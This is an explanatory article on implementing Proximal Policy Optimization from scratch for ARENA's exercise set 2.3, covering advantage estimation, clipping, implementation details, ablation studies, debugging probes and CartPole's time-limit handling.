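# ARENA chapter 2.3: exercises on implementing Proximal Policy Optimization from scratch

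## The algorithm: advantage estimation and clipped updates, 2015 to 2017

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a program's behaviour through trial and error using a numerical reward. Learners write and train it themselves in exercise set 2.3 at ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp in London with a focus on AI safety. *PPO and RLHF*, a page from the independent companion course arena-in-12-weeks, lists the training tasks in order: a small balancing problem named CartPole, Atari games, and robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. ARENA's report on its May–June 2026 run lists PPO in a week on reinforcement learning that ends with language models. Most of the mathematics comes from two papers with John Schulman as first author, published in 2015 and 2017.

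### CartPole and the basic terms

In CartPole a cart slides along a track with a pole balanced on top, and the program has to keep the pole up. At every step it receives a state of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then chooses one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right. Each step earns a reward of +1, including the step on which the pole falls, according to *Cart Pole*, Gymnasium's documentation of the standard version. An episode is one attempt. It terminates when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and a time limit can also cut it off. Quarel (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun*, a set of ARENA lecture slides, that the program starts with no knowledge of poles, carts or physics and has to work everything out from those four numbers.

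The return is the sum of all rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps in the future is weighted by about 0.37.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given state. In PPO the policy is a neural network, usually called the actor. For CartPole it takes the four numbers that describe the state and outputs two probabilities, say 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, and the program picks an action at random with those probabilities. A second network, the critic, takes the same state and outputs V(s), a prediction of the return from that state onward. With a reward of +1 per step and γ = 0.99, a prediction of 10 corresponds to ten or eleven more steps of balancing.

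### The policy gradient and the baseline

The obvious way to train the actor would be to differentiate the return with respect to the network's weights θ, but the reward comes out of a simulator that may not be differentiable. Policy gradient methods get round this. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the simulator's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the simulator's terms then drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, goes through the derivation and arrives at

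∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t R · ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

where J is the expected return, R is the total reward of the episode and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The term ∇log π_θ is the direction in weight space that makes this action more likely. The number in front of it sets how hard to push. Since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, the return G_t can replace R without changing the expected gradient.

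The estimate is still very noisy, as CartPole shows. Every reward is +1, so every return is positive and the update pushes every action in the batch upward, including the ones that made the pole fall. Learning then depends on good actions getting a slightly larger push than bad ones. *A Practical Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case with two actions from one state, both with positive returns, one above the average and one below. If the returns were 12 and 8 and the average was 10, the uncorrected weights would be +12 and +8. Subtracting the average changes them to +2 and −2, so the better action gains probability and the worse one loses it.

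That subtraction leaves the expected gradient as it was. For any number b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action drawn,

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. The critic's prediction V(s) is a natural choice for b(s). The difference between how an action turned out and what the critic expected from that state is the advantage. A badly trained critic reduces the noise less, but as long as its only job is to be subtracted, it adds no bias. The guarantee lapses once the critic's predictions also stand in for rewards that the program has not yet seen, and practical advantage estimates do use them that way.

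### Generalized advantage estimation

To compute G_t − V(s_t) exactly, a program must wait for the end of the episode, and the result then carries the randomness of every later action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, build their estimate from the error in a single prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

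This compares the critic's prediction before the step with one real reward plus the critic's prediction after it. If the critic were perfect, δ_t would be an unbiased estimate of the advantage. With a real critic, any mistake in V(s_{t+1}) goes straight into the estimate. One can use two real rewards before falling back on the critic, or three, or k. The critic's mistake then shrinks by a factor γ^k, while the noise from real rewards grows. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages over all values of k, with weights that decay by a factor λ each time, and the average collapses into a short formula:

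A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to work from 1998 and 2009 but present the general analysis as their own. Implementations compute the sum in one pass, working backward from the last step with A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}.

The recursion needs care at episode ends. PPO learns from a rollout, a fixed-length batch of experience collected with the current policy, and one rollout can contain several episodes back to back. The entry after a fall belongs to a fresh attempt. So with d_t = 1 when step t ends the episode and 0 otherwise, the working version is

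δ_t = r_t + γ(1 − d_t)V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
A_t = δ_t + γλ(1 − d_t)A_{t+1}

The mask in the upper line removes the next state's value when the episode has ended, and the mask in the lower line stops advantages from a new episode from carrying back into the previous one. arena-in-12-weeks tests this by putting a nonsense value of 123 after the terminal step, changing it to −999, and checking that no advantage changes. When a rollout stops in the middle of an episode, no mask applies, and the critic's value for the last state serves as the estimate of all later rewards.

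In a three-step example of the recursion, the reward is 1 at each step, the critic always predicts 10, and the pole falls on the third step. With γ = 0.99, the error on each of the first two steps is 1 + 9.9 − 10 = 0.9. On the third step the next value is masked, so the error is 1 − 10 = −9. With λ = 0.95, γλ is 0.9405, and working backward gives advantages of −9, then 0.9 − 0.9405 × 9 ≈ −7.56, then 0.9 − 0.9405 × 7.56 ≈ −6.21.

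| Step | Error δ_t | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −6.21 | −7.03 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −7.56 | −8.01 |
| 3 (pole falls) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

At λ = 0 each advantage is the one-step error. The first two actions get slightly positive advantages, so the update would make them more likely, even though the pole fell moments later. At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the actual return minus V(s_t), which is 2.97 − 10 for the first step. This version is unbiased however poor the critic is, but it is the noisiest. At λ = 0.95 the fall also lowers the advantages of earlier actions, by a little less the further back they are. Some of those actions may have been sensible pushes. You can't tell from a single fall which push was the mistake, so the method relies on averaging over many episodes.

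The parameters γ and λ appear as a product, but Schulman and colleagues warn that they behave differently. In their setting, where the true goal is the undiscounted total reward, any γ below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic, whereas λ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. By their rule of thumb, γ = 0.99 alone ignores effects beyond roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and with λ = 0.95 as well, the estimate largely ignores prediction errors more than about 17 steps ahead.

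The 2015 experiments support intermediate values of γ and λ. In cart-pole balancing, γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results, averaged over 21 random seeds. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99. The evidence against λ = 0 is stronger than the evidence against λ = 1. The one-step estimate (λ = 0) had excessive bias and performed poorly, while λ = 1 did about as well as λ = 0.96 on the task of standing up from the floor. All these runs used trust region policy optimization, an older update rule, so they test the advantage estimate and not PPO.

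### The clipped objective

A policy gradient estimate holds only for the policy that collected the data. Each update changes the policy, so strictly speaking the program should then discard the rollout and collect another, which is wasteful. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking more gradient steps on the same batch often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

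Reusing data requires a measure of how far the policy has moved. The probability ratio ρ_t is the probability of the sampled action under the updated policy divided by its probability at the time of collection, so it starts at 1. The 2017 paper writes it as r_t(θ), which is easy to mistake for the reward. Maximising the average of ρ_t A_t instead of the logarithmic form reweights old data to suit the new policy, a standard technique called importance sampling. Quarel's slides give a partial derivation of this objective from the logarithmic one and openly leave a step unresolved. Because ∇ρ_t = ρ_t ∇log π_θ, the two objectives have the same gradient at ρ_t = 1, and the first step on a fresh rollout is an ordinary policy gradient step.

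Left alone, though, ρ_t A_t rewards raising the ratio of a good action without limit. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) dealt with this by imposing a hard cap on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the old policy and the new one. It works, but it needs second-order approximations and the conjugate gradient algorithm, and it does not combine with networks that use dropout or that share weights between actor and critic. PPO replaces the cap with a change to the objective itself:

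L^CLIP = average of min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

Here clip forces the ratio into the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The four cases below use ε = 0.2.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ_t | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | remains, raises the probability |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |
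| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | remains, lowers the probability |

The gradient vanishes when the policy has already moved far in the favourable direction: a good action is now much more likely, or a bad one much less likely. It remains when the policy has moved the wrong way, so the error can still be corrected. This is what the minimum is for. With the clipped term alone, all four gradients would be zero, and an action that had drifted the wrong way would get no push back. (The prose in Sun and colleagues' tutorial gives 1 + ε as the limit for negative advantages. Their equation has 1 − ε, which is right.)

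The clipping limit is relative to an action's old probability. An action that had probability 0.5 stops earning credit at 0.6, and one that had 0.05 stops at 0.06. For an action that had 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Lambert writes that clipping ensures the policy cannot change too drastically, which seems to me too strong, because clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio past the limit. The actor's weights affect many states at once, so gradients from other samples can still push a ratio well past 1.2.

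### The full loss and the training loop

The critic needs training too, and the actor needs a reason not to settle on one action too early. Schulman and colleagues combine the three aims in a single quantity to maximise:

L = L^CLIP − c₁(V(s_t) − V_targ)² + c₂S

The squared term is the value loss, which pulls the critic's prediction toward a target. A common target is the advantage plus the old prediction. In the three-step example, that gives about 3.79, 2.44 and 1, all far below the critic's prediction of 10. The 2015 paper compared this kind of target with the plain discounted return and found no noticeable difference. S is the policy's entropy, Σ_a π(a|s) log(1/π(a|s)), which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. For CartPole's two actions, it is highest at an even split and zero when one action is certain. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ weight the value loss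 and the entropy. Optimisers in standard libraries minimise, so code flips the sign of the whole expression.

Training alternates between collecting data and learning from it. First, N copies of the environment run for T steps each under the current policy. The program stores the states, actions, rewards, end-of-episode flags, critic values and log probabilities, and computes the advantages once. Then it shuffles the N × T steps into minibatches and goes through them K times, recomputing the probabilities and values while the stored quantities stay fixed. Finally, it discards the rollout and collects another.

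In the 2017 Atari settings, 8 environment copies run for 128 steps each, giving 1,024 steps per rollout. With minibatches of 256 and three passes, each rollout yields 12 gradient steps. The MuJoCo settings reuse data much more, with 2,048 steps, minibatches of 64 and ten passes giving 320 gradient steps for each environment copy. Clipping matters a good deal here because only the first of those steps is a plain policy gradient step.

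### What the 2017 paper tested

In the most direct test of clipping, Schulman and colleagues compared it with its alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks in MuJoCo, with one million steps of training and three random seeds per task. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged over the 21 runs. The average was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. With clipping, it was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 0.2 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3.

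"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also evaluates a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. With a fixed coefficient, the best score was 0.72. An adaptive version, which doubles the coefficient when the policy changes too much and halves it when the policy changes too little, reached 0.74.

The results clearly show that the update needs some restraint, although the unrestrained version's average is negative only because of one task, HalfCheetah, where it did far worse than random. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker, because the gap between 0.82 and 0.74 rests on three seeds per task and clipping at 0.3 did worse than several of the penalty settings. These runs used separate networks for actor and critic and no entropy bonus, so they did not test the other two terms of the loss.

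PPO outperformed other algorithms, including TRPO and the actor-critic method A2C, on almost all of the same seven tasks. The paper also demonstrates PPO training a simulated humanoid to run toward a moving target and to get up off the ground while cubes pelt it, but does not compare PPO with other methods there.

The results on Atari were more mixed. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares PPO on 49 games, with three runs each, with A2C and with ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that also learns from stored past experience. PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one on average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners. On average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. The paper's summary, that PPO performs similarly to ACER while being much simpler, is fair with regard to speed and simplicity, but less so with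 regard to the final score. On Breakout, PPO had the lowest mean final score of the three, 274.8 against 303.0 for A2C and 456.4 for ACER.

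## From the paper to working code, 2017 to 2022

The score of 274.8 on Breakout was a poor guide to what PPO could do. OpenAI released code with the paper in July 2017 and kept revising it until January 2020. In that time the score fell by more than half, then rose well above its starting point. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2022 ICLR Blog Track post by Shengyi Huang and co-authors, traces the revisions and compares them with results from independent libraries, including CleanRL, Stable-Baselines3 and RLlib.

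| Code | Breakout score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first version, July 2017 | 274.8 | 3 runs of 10 million steps |
| OpenAI's ppo2, October 2018 | 114.26 | not listed |
| OpenAI's ppo2, January 2020 | 409.27 ± 30.98 | 3 runs |
| CleanRL | about 402 | 2 runs of 10 million steps |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 398.03 ± 33.28 | 1 run of 10 million steps |
| RLlib | 201 | 1 run of 25 million steps |

The ppo2 code is a rewrite from November 2017 that uses a graphics processor more efficiently by feeding observations from many simulations to the network in one batch. Huang's team treat its last version, commit ea25b9e, as the official implementation. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 follow it closely.

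This comparison is not controlled, because the runs are few and differ in length, and some settings changed along with the code. The 2017 Atari settings shrink the clipping parameter ε to zero over training and make three passes over each rollout, while the ppo2 defaults hold ε at 0.1 and make four passes. (The post describes a shrinking ε as off by default in one place and on by default in another.) On the simulated robot Hopper, the three OpenAI versions scored about 2,250, 2,316 and 2,449, so a researcher who tested only on Hopper would hardly have noticed a problem.

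A reader could not have reproduced OpenAI's implementation from the paper alone. Schulman and colleagues give the objective, the main settings and a short outline of the training loop, and they conclude that PPO needs "only few lines of code change" to an ordinary policy gradient program. OpenAI's code also sets the initial weights by a specific rule, rescales the advantages and limits the size of the gradient, none of which the paper describes. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation page *PPO* warns users of modifications "not documented by OpenAI".

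### How much of PPO's success came from the code

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined how much of PPO's lead over its predecessor, TRPO, came from implementation choices. They found nine extras in OpenAI's PPO code that the matching TRPO code lacked, including reward scaling, observation normalization and a decaying learning rate. They then trained both algorithms with and without the extras on three MuJoCo tasks, using at least 80 agents for each estimate.

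| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the top and bottom rows, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither method has the extras, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The update rule therefore explains none of the gap on Walker2d, about a fifth on Hopper and two fifths on Humanoid. This supports the main conclusion that the code accounts for most of PPO's gain.

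Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the extras are equal, but their Humanoid results don't support this. With the extras, TRPO scores 224 points higher than PPO, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (979 to 1,083 for TRPO and 785 to 827 for PPO).

They also removed clipping from PPO and scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. The Hopper and Humanoid scores are close to those of full PPO, but the Walker2d score is 425 points lower. PPO without clipping had done disastrously in the 2017 experiment. In the later study, however, they searched for the best combination of extras for the unclipped version, and the settings they chose had policy learning rates five to eight times lower than those for full PPO. Smaller steps also keep the policy close to the old one. It is plausible that PPO needs some form of restraint,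 and that clipping is a convenient one that allows larger steps. Clipping does not strictly limit the probability ratios, since the largest ones in the Humanoid runs with clipping consistently exceeded 1 + ε.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, covered far more choices, building one program with more than 50 switchable choices and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Because choices interact, the researchers sorted them into eight groups and randomly sampled settings within one group at a time, leaving the rest near the ppo2 defaults. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly the best score a user would get after trying 20 configurations. A finding of "little effect" therefore means little effect after some tuning, and a learner who runs a single configuration may see a different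 result.

Andrychowicz and colleagues favoured PPO's objective, which beat the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. They did not test TRPO, so this result does not conflict with the 2020 comparison above.

### The 37 details and the core of the program

Both studies used only simulated robots, and neither shows a reader how to put the pieces together. Huang's team set out to fill that gap by reproducing the official implementation faithfully. They did not test which parts of it are worth having. The ICLR Blog Track post links each detail to the relevant line of OpenAI's code. It covers 13 core details, plus 9 for Atari, 9 for continuous actions such as a robot's joint forces, 5 for networks with a memory component (LSTMs), and 1 for MultiDiscrete actions, in which the program makes several discrete choices at once. Some of the core details, such as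 the clipped objective and the entropy bonus, are in the PPO paper, but most of the others are easy to miss.

The first core detail is that the parallel copies of the environment carry on from one rollout to the next. A copy whose episode ends resets at once. After the last step of a rollout, the program keeps each copy's latest observation and end-of-episode flag, so the next rollout starts where this one stopped. A common mistake is to collect one whole episode at a time. An Atari episode can last 100,000 steps, and storing all of them before the first update would use a lot of memory. With 128-step rollouts, the program would update its policy about 780 times during such an episode.

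The official code sets the initial weights by orthogonal initialization, which draws a random matrix whose rows or columns are at right angles and then multiplies it by a scale. The scale is √2 for hidden layers, 1 for the critic's output and 0.01 for the policy's output, and all biases start at zero. The 0.01 scale makes the initial policy choose each action with almost equal probability in every state. In CartPole, for example, outputs of 0.01 and −0.01 give the two pushes probabilities of about 0.505 and 0.495.

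Two details concern Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of its recent size plus a small constant, epsilon, which prevents division by zero. OpenAI's code sets epsilon to 1e-5, while PyTorch's default is 1e-8. For a weight whose gradient stays around 1e-5, the larger value halves the step and the smaller one leaves it almost unchanged. OpenAI's code also decays the learning rate linearly to zero, starting from 2.5e-4 on Atari and 3e-4 on MuJoCo. The 2017 paper mentions this decay for Atari but lists 3e-4 for its MuJoCo benchmark without mentioning decay.

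The shuffled minibatches have to cover every step of the rollout exactly once per pass. Some programs instead draw each minibatch independently. With four minibatches of 256 drawn from 1,024 steps, each pass would then miss about 32% of the data.

Within each minibatch, the code subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a minibatch held only the three advantages from the earlier CartPole example at λ = 0.95: −6.21, −7.56 and −9. Their mean is −7.59 and their standard deviation about 1.14, so they become roughly 1.2, 0 and −1.2. This keeps the scale of the update consistent whatever the size of the rewards, but it also turns the first advantage positive, so the update will make that action more likely even though it went worse than the critic expected.

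Before each weight update, the program treats all the gradients of the actor and critic as one vector. If the vector's length is more than 0.5, the program scales it down to that length. A gradient of length 2 would keep its direction, with every entry multiplied by 0.25.

OpenAI's official code also logs diagnostics, including the clip fraction and the approximate KL divergence. The clip fraction is the share of samples whose probability ratio, ρ, is outside the clipping range. The approximate KL divergence estimates how far the policy has moved since the data was collected. The code computes it by averaging −log ρ, but Huang's team point to a less noisy estimate, the average of (ρ − 1) − log ρ. The added term, ρ − 1, averages zero over actions from the old policy, so the expected value stays the same, but no sample can be negative. At ρ = 1.2, the first formula gives −0.18 and the second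 gives 0.018.

These numbers help because a faulty PPO program often runs without an error message. The ICLR Blog Track post recommends checking that every ratio equals 1 on the first minibatch of the first pass, when the old and new policies are still identical. Any other value means the program did not correctly reconstruct the probabilities it used during collection. The approximate KL divergence generally stayed below 0.02 in the team's runs, and a much higher value usually indicates a bug.

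Huang's team copied the official code faithfully, including its flaws. For example, CartPole has a time limit of 500 steps, and the official code treats an episode that reaches the limit as though the pole had fallen, with no future reward. They kept this behaviour, though they think the code should use the critic's estimate of future reward instead.

### Which details help

The clearest dispute is over value-loss clipping, which limits how far the critic's prediction can move in one round of training. In place of the plain squared error, OpenAI's code uses

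L^V = max( (V − V_targ)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_targ)² )

where V_old is the prediction from before the update. Take an old prediction of 10, a target of 3.79 and ε = 0.2. Once the new prediction has dropped to 9, the plain error is 5.21² ≈ 27.1. The clipped prediction is 9.8, with an error of 6.01² ≈ 36.1. The maximum picks the larger number, which no longer depends on V, so the gradient is zero even though the critic is still far from its target.

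Part of the trouble with value clipping is that an ε of 0.2 is a sensible limit for a ratio that starts at 1, but the critic's predictions can be in the tens or hundreds. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the critic a separate threshold for this reason, and notes that many implementations leave value clipping out.

The two large studies tested several of the core details:

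| Detail | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | orthogonal initialization helped | small final policy layer helped, by 66% on Humanoid |
| Learning-rate decay | helped | helped on 4 of 5 tasks, slightly except on Ant (15%) |
| Value-loss clipping | no benefit | harmful at every threshold |
| Advantage normalization | not tested | little effect |
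| Gradient clipping | not tested separately | small benefit |
| Adam's epsilon | not tested | no difference |

The entries for Engstrom and colleagues come from a separate experiment on Humanoid and Walker2d. The team trained agents with all 16 combinations of four extras, using five seeds and a range of learning rates. The fourth extra was reward scaling.

Neither study found a reason to keep value-loss clipping, and Huang's team kept it only for fidelity to the original code. Someone who wants the best possible agent can reasonably drop it. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) does so on the grounds that it needs a strong baseline, not an exact copy. The paper credits the finding to the 2022 post, which was reporting the results of the two earlier studies.

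Advantage normalization has become more contentious. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it to keep the policy gradient at a stable scale. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, call it "fundamentally problematic". They argue that advantages should shrink toward zero as a policy approaches its best, so that the updates fade out. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation scales the remaining noise back up to full size. Subtracting the mean can also reverse an advantage's sign, as in the three-step example.

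They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on a separate mathematics competition. This is good evidence for their setting, where the reward comes only at the end of an answer and the model gets nearly everything right. They had also changed the clipping rule and the critic, so the result may not carry over to a standard PPO program on CartPole.

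Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, defined an algorithm's sensitivity as how much its average score improves when it is tuned separately for each task instead of using the best single configuration. If separate tuning gave 0.9 and the best single configuration gave 0.7, the sensitivity would be 0.2. Across 4.3 million PPO runs on simulated robots, the kinds of normalization that raised the tuned score also raised the sensitivity, while the others had a negligible effect on performance. This undercuts a common reason for normalizing, that it makes PPO easier to tune.

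Andrychowicz and colleagues found that running more parallel copies of the environment sharply reduced performance on some robots, but they held the total amount of data per rollout fixed, so each copy ran for fewer steps. Huang's team replied that training should be judged by wall-clock time, since a faster program can train for longer. More recently, in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues let the rollout grow with the number of copies and kept the minibatch size and learning rate fixed. In a demanding physics environment, standard configurations stopped improving before ten billion steps, while PPO with over a million copies kept improving up to a trillion. The two results are compatible because extra copies help when they bring extra data, but can hurt if they only split the same data into shorter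 pieces.

### CleanRL and the single-file design

OpenAI's code was public all along, but Huang's team say its modular design made it hard to follow. For instance, the rule for initial weights is in a folder for a different algorithm, A2C. Splitting code this way suits large software projects, but it scatters the details that a learner needs to see together.

*CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021) describes a library that puts every detail of an algorithm into a single file. The basic PPO program that accompanies the 2022 post has 322 lines, and the Atari version changes about 40 of them. A reader can follow the whole algorithm from top to bottom, and comparing two files shows exactly what changed between two experiments. However, a correction to duplicated code, such as the advantage calculation, has to go into every file that contains a copy, and the code is harder to reorganise.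 Stable-Baselines3 instead hides the algorithm behind an object-oriented interface, which suits people who want to use PPO more than study it. Researchers still use the single-file style. For example, *ANO* (2026) compares five algorithms in one shared CleanRL-style codebase so that they differ in as little else as possible.

*Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, part of CleanRL's documentation, compares CleanRL's program with OpenAI's. On CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, CleanRL averaged 492.40 ± 13.05 and OpenAI's code 497.54 ± 4.02. The difference is well within the spread, but this is a weak test because both programs score close to the maximum. On MountainCar, another small control problem, both scored −200, the lowest possible score. Breakout is a more informative test, and CleanRL scored 416.31 ± 43.92 there, against 406.57 ± 31.55 for OpenAI's code. Huang's team use a score of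 400 on Breakout as a rule of thumb for whether a PPO program is faithful, and report that many public programs don't reach it.

Later tests support the caution about other people's code. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five PPO implementations on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game and settings matched to the 2017 paper. OpenAI's code, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 beat a professional human tester's score in half of their runs. RLlib and another library, Tianshou, did so in fewer than 15%. Hundal and colleagues suspect serious bugs in those two, but looked for causes only in the three stronger programs. Tianshou's published Breakout score is about 400, so mismatched settings could also be the cause.

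Even the three stronger programs differed significantly on nine games. One cause, unrelated to PPO itself, was that OpenAI's code allowed longer episodes than the other two. With the same limit of 108,000 frames, its average score on Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 848,000, in line with the others, and the differences on three games disappeared. Switching off gradient clipping in all three programs had no effect, and neither did switching off a gradient-averaging step that only OpenAI's code has. The differences on the other six games remain unexplained.

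## The exercises: CartPole, Breakout and MuJoCo

The order of set 2.3 is known from the companion course, arena-in-12-weeks. Its learners read Section 0 and then complete Sections 1 and 2, which must supply the agent and its update because they come before any training. Section 3 starts with five tiny test environments, called probes, followed by a first CartPole run with the standard reward and a subsection on reward shaping. Section 4 covers Atari and Section 5 covers MuJoCo. Learners on the companion course stop before reward shaping and go straight to the RLHF exercises.

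A learner can test the update before setting up a training environment. An example in arena-in-12-weeks uses four made-up states that share no weights, and gives two of the sampled actions an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. After six gradient steps, the first two actions should be more likely, the other two less likely, and the critic's error smaller. The stored probabilities and advantages should be unchanged. This last check catches programs that overwrite the old probabilities at every step, which keeps the ratio at 1, so clipping never takes effect.

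### Five probes

Bugs are hard to diagnose on CartPole because different faults can produce similar learning curves. If a run stalls at a score of 100, the cause could be a faulty advantage calculation, a sign error in the loss or a bad learning rate. A probe is an environment so small that a learner can work out the right answer by hand. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide from an open-source library, describes a sequence of five probes and recommends Andy Jones's blog post on debugging. The table gives a simple version of each probe.

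| Probe | Set-up | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant reward | one state, one step, reward 1 | critic predicts 1 | fault in the value loss |
| 2. Reward depends on observation | observation is +1 or −1, and the reward equals it | critic predicts +1 or −1 to match | critic does not learn from its input |
| 3. Delayed reward | two steps, reward 1 at the end | critic predicts γ, then 1 | fault in discounting |
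| 4. Choice of action | one state, one action pays +1 and the other −1 | actor almost always picks the first | fault in the policy loss or update |
| 5. Everything together | the better action depends on the observation | actor switches with the observation | fault in batching, settings or the algorithm as a whole |

Wrong answers can also help identify the bug. In the second probe, a critic that doesn't use its input settles on 0, the average reward. In the third, a program that omits discounting predicts 1 for both states. This is hard to distinguish from the right answer at γ = 0.99, so a lower value such as 0.5 makes a better test. In the fourth, a sign error in the policy loss makes the actor reliably pick the worse action.

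The fifth probe can catch bugs that the other four miss. For example, a shuffling error might pair each action and its advantage with the wrong observation while leaving the critic's data in order. This does no harm in the fourth probe, which has only one observation, but in the fifth it prevents the actor from learning which action goes with which observation.

Probes also take little compute. AgileRL's PPO example trains on the first two for 1,000 steps each and on the others for 3,000 to 5,000. The library has a similar sequence for language models, starting with a probe in which the prompt is fixed and the model has to produce a single digit.

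A program can pass all five probes and still be wrong. The correct values in the third probe are the same for every λ, so a mistake in λ can go unnoticed. None of the probes reaches a time limit, which many CartPole programs handle incorrectly.

### The 500-step limit in CartPole

A CartPole episode terminates when the pole falls. If the pole is still up after 500 steps, the environment truncates the episode instead, stopping it for a reason outside the task. A policy that gets this far is doing well, since Gymnasium sets the threshold for success at an average of 475 steps per episode.

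With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a pole that never falls has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose the critic has learned this value, and the episode reaches its time limit with the pole upright. If the program uses the critic's value for the last state, the prediction error is 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If it treats the time-out as a fall, the error is 1 − 100 = −99. GAE with λ = 0.95 then carries this error backward, giving an action ten steps earlier an advantage of about −54 even though the pole never fell.

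The critic can't learn to correct this, because its four inputs don't include the elapsed time. If it trained on full returns from 500-step episodes, its estimate would settle near 80, the average over the episode, which is too low at the start and far too high at the end.

The fix needs two flags. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library for fast advantage calculations, writes the recursion in a form equivalent to

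δ_t = r_t + γ(1 − term_t)V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
A_t = δ_t + γλ(1 − term_t)(1 − trunc_t)A_{t+1}

where term_t is 1 if the episode terminated at step t and trunc_t is 1 if the time limit cut it off. Only termination removes the next state's value, but both stop advantages from leaking between episodes. A recursion with a single flag is right only if every episode ends in a fall. (The formula in arena-in-12-weeks has one flag, which only a fall sets. It values the last state correctly but lets the next episode's advantages leak back across a time-out.)

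V(s_{t+1}) is also easy to get wrong. Parallel environments often reset as soon as an episode ends, so the next observation in the rollout is not the one that followed the episode's last action. The program has to save the real last observation separately and use the critic to estimate its value.

This was easy to get wrong in older code. Before version 0.26 of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, each step returned a single `done` flag, and the reason the episode ended was in a separate dictionary that many programmers didn't know about. In July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is another reinforcement learning algorithm) and found that only one handled the difference correctly. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the maintainers chose a change that would break old programs because a compatible one would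 have let the mistake continue unnoticed.

OpenAI's official PPO code and the faithful copy by Huang's team both count the time-out as a fall, so a learner who compares results with either is using a reference with this flaw.

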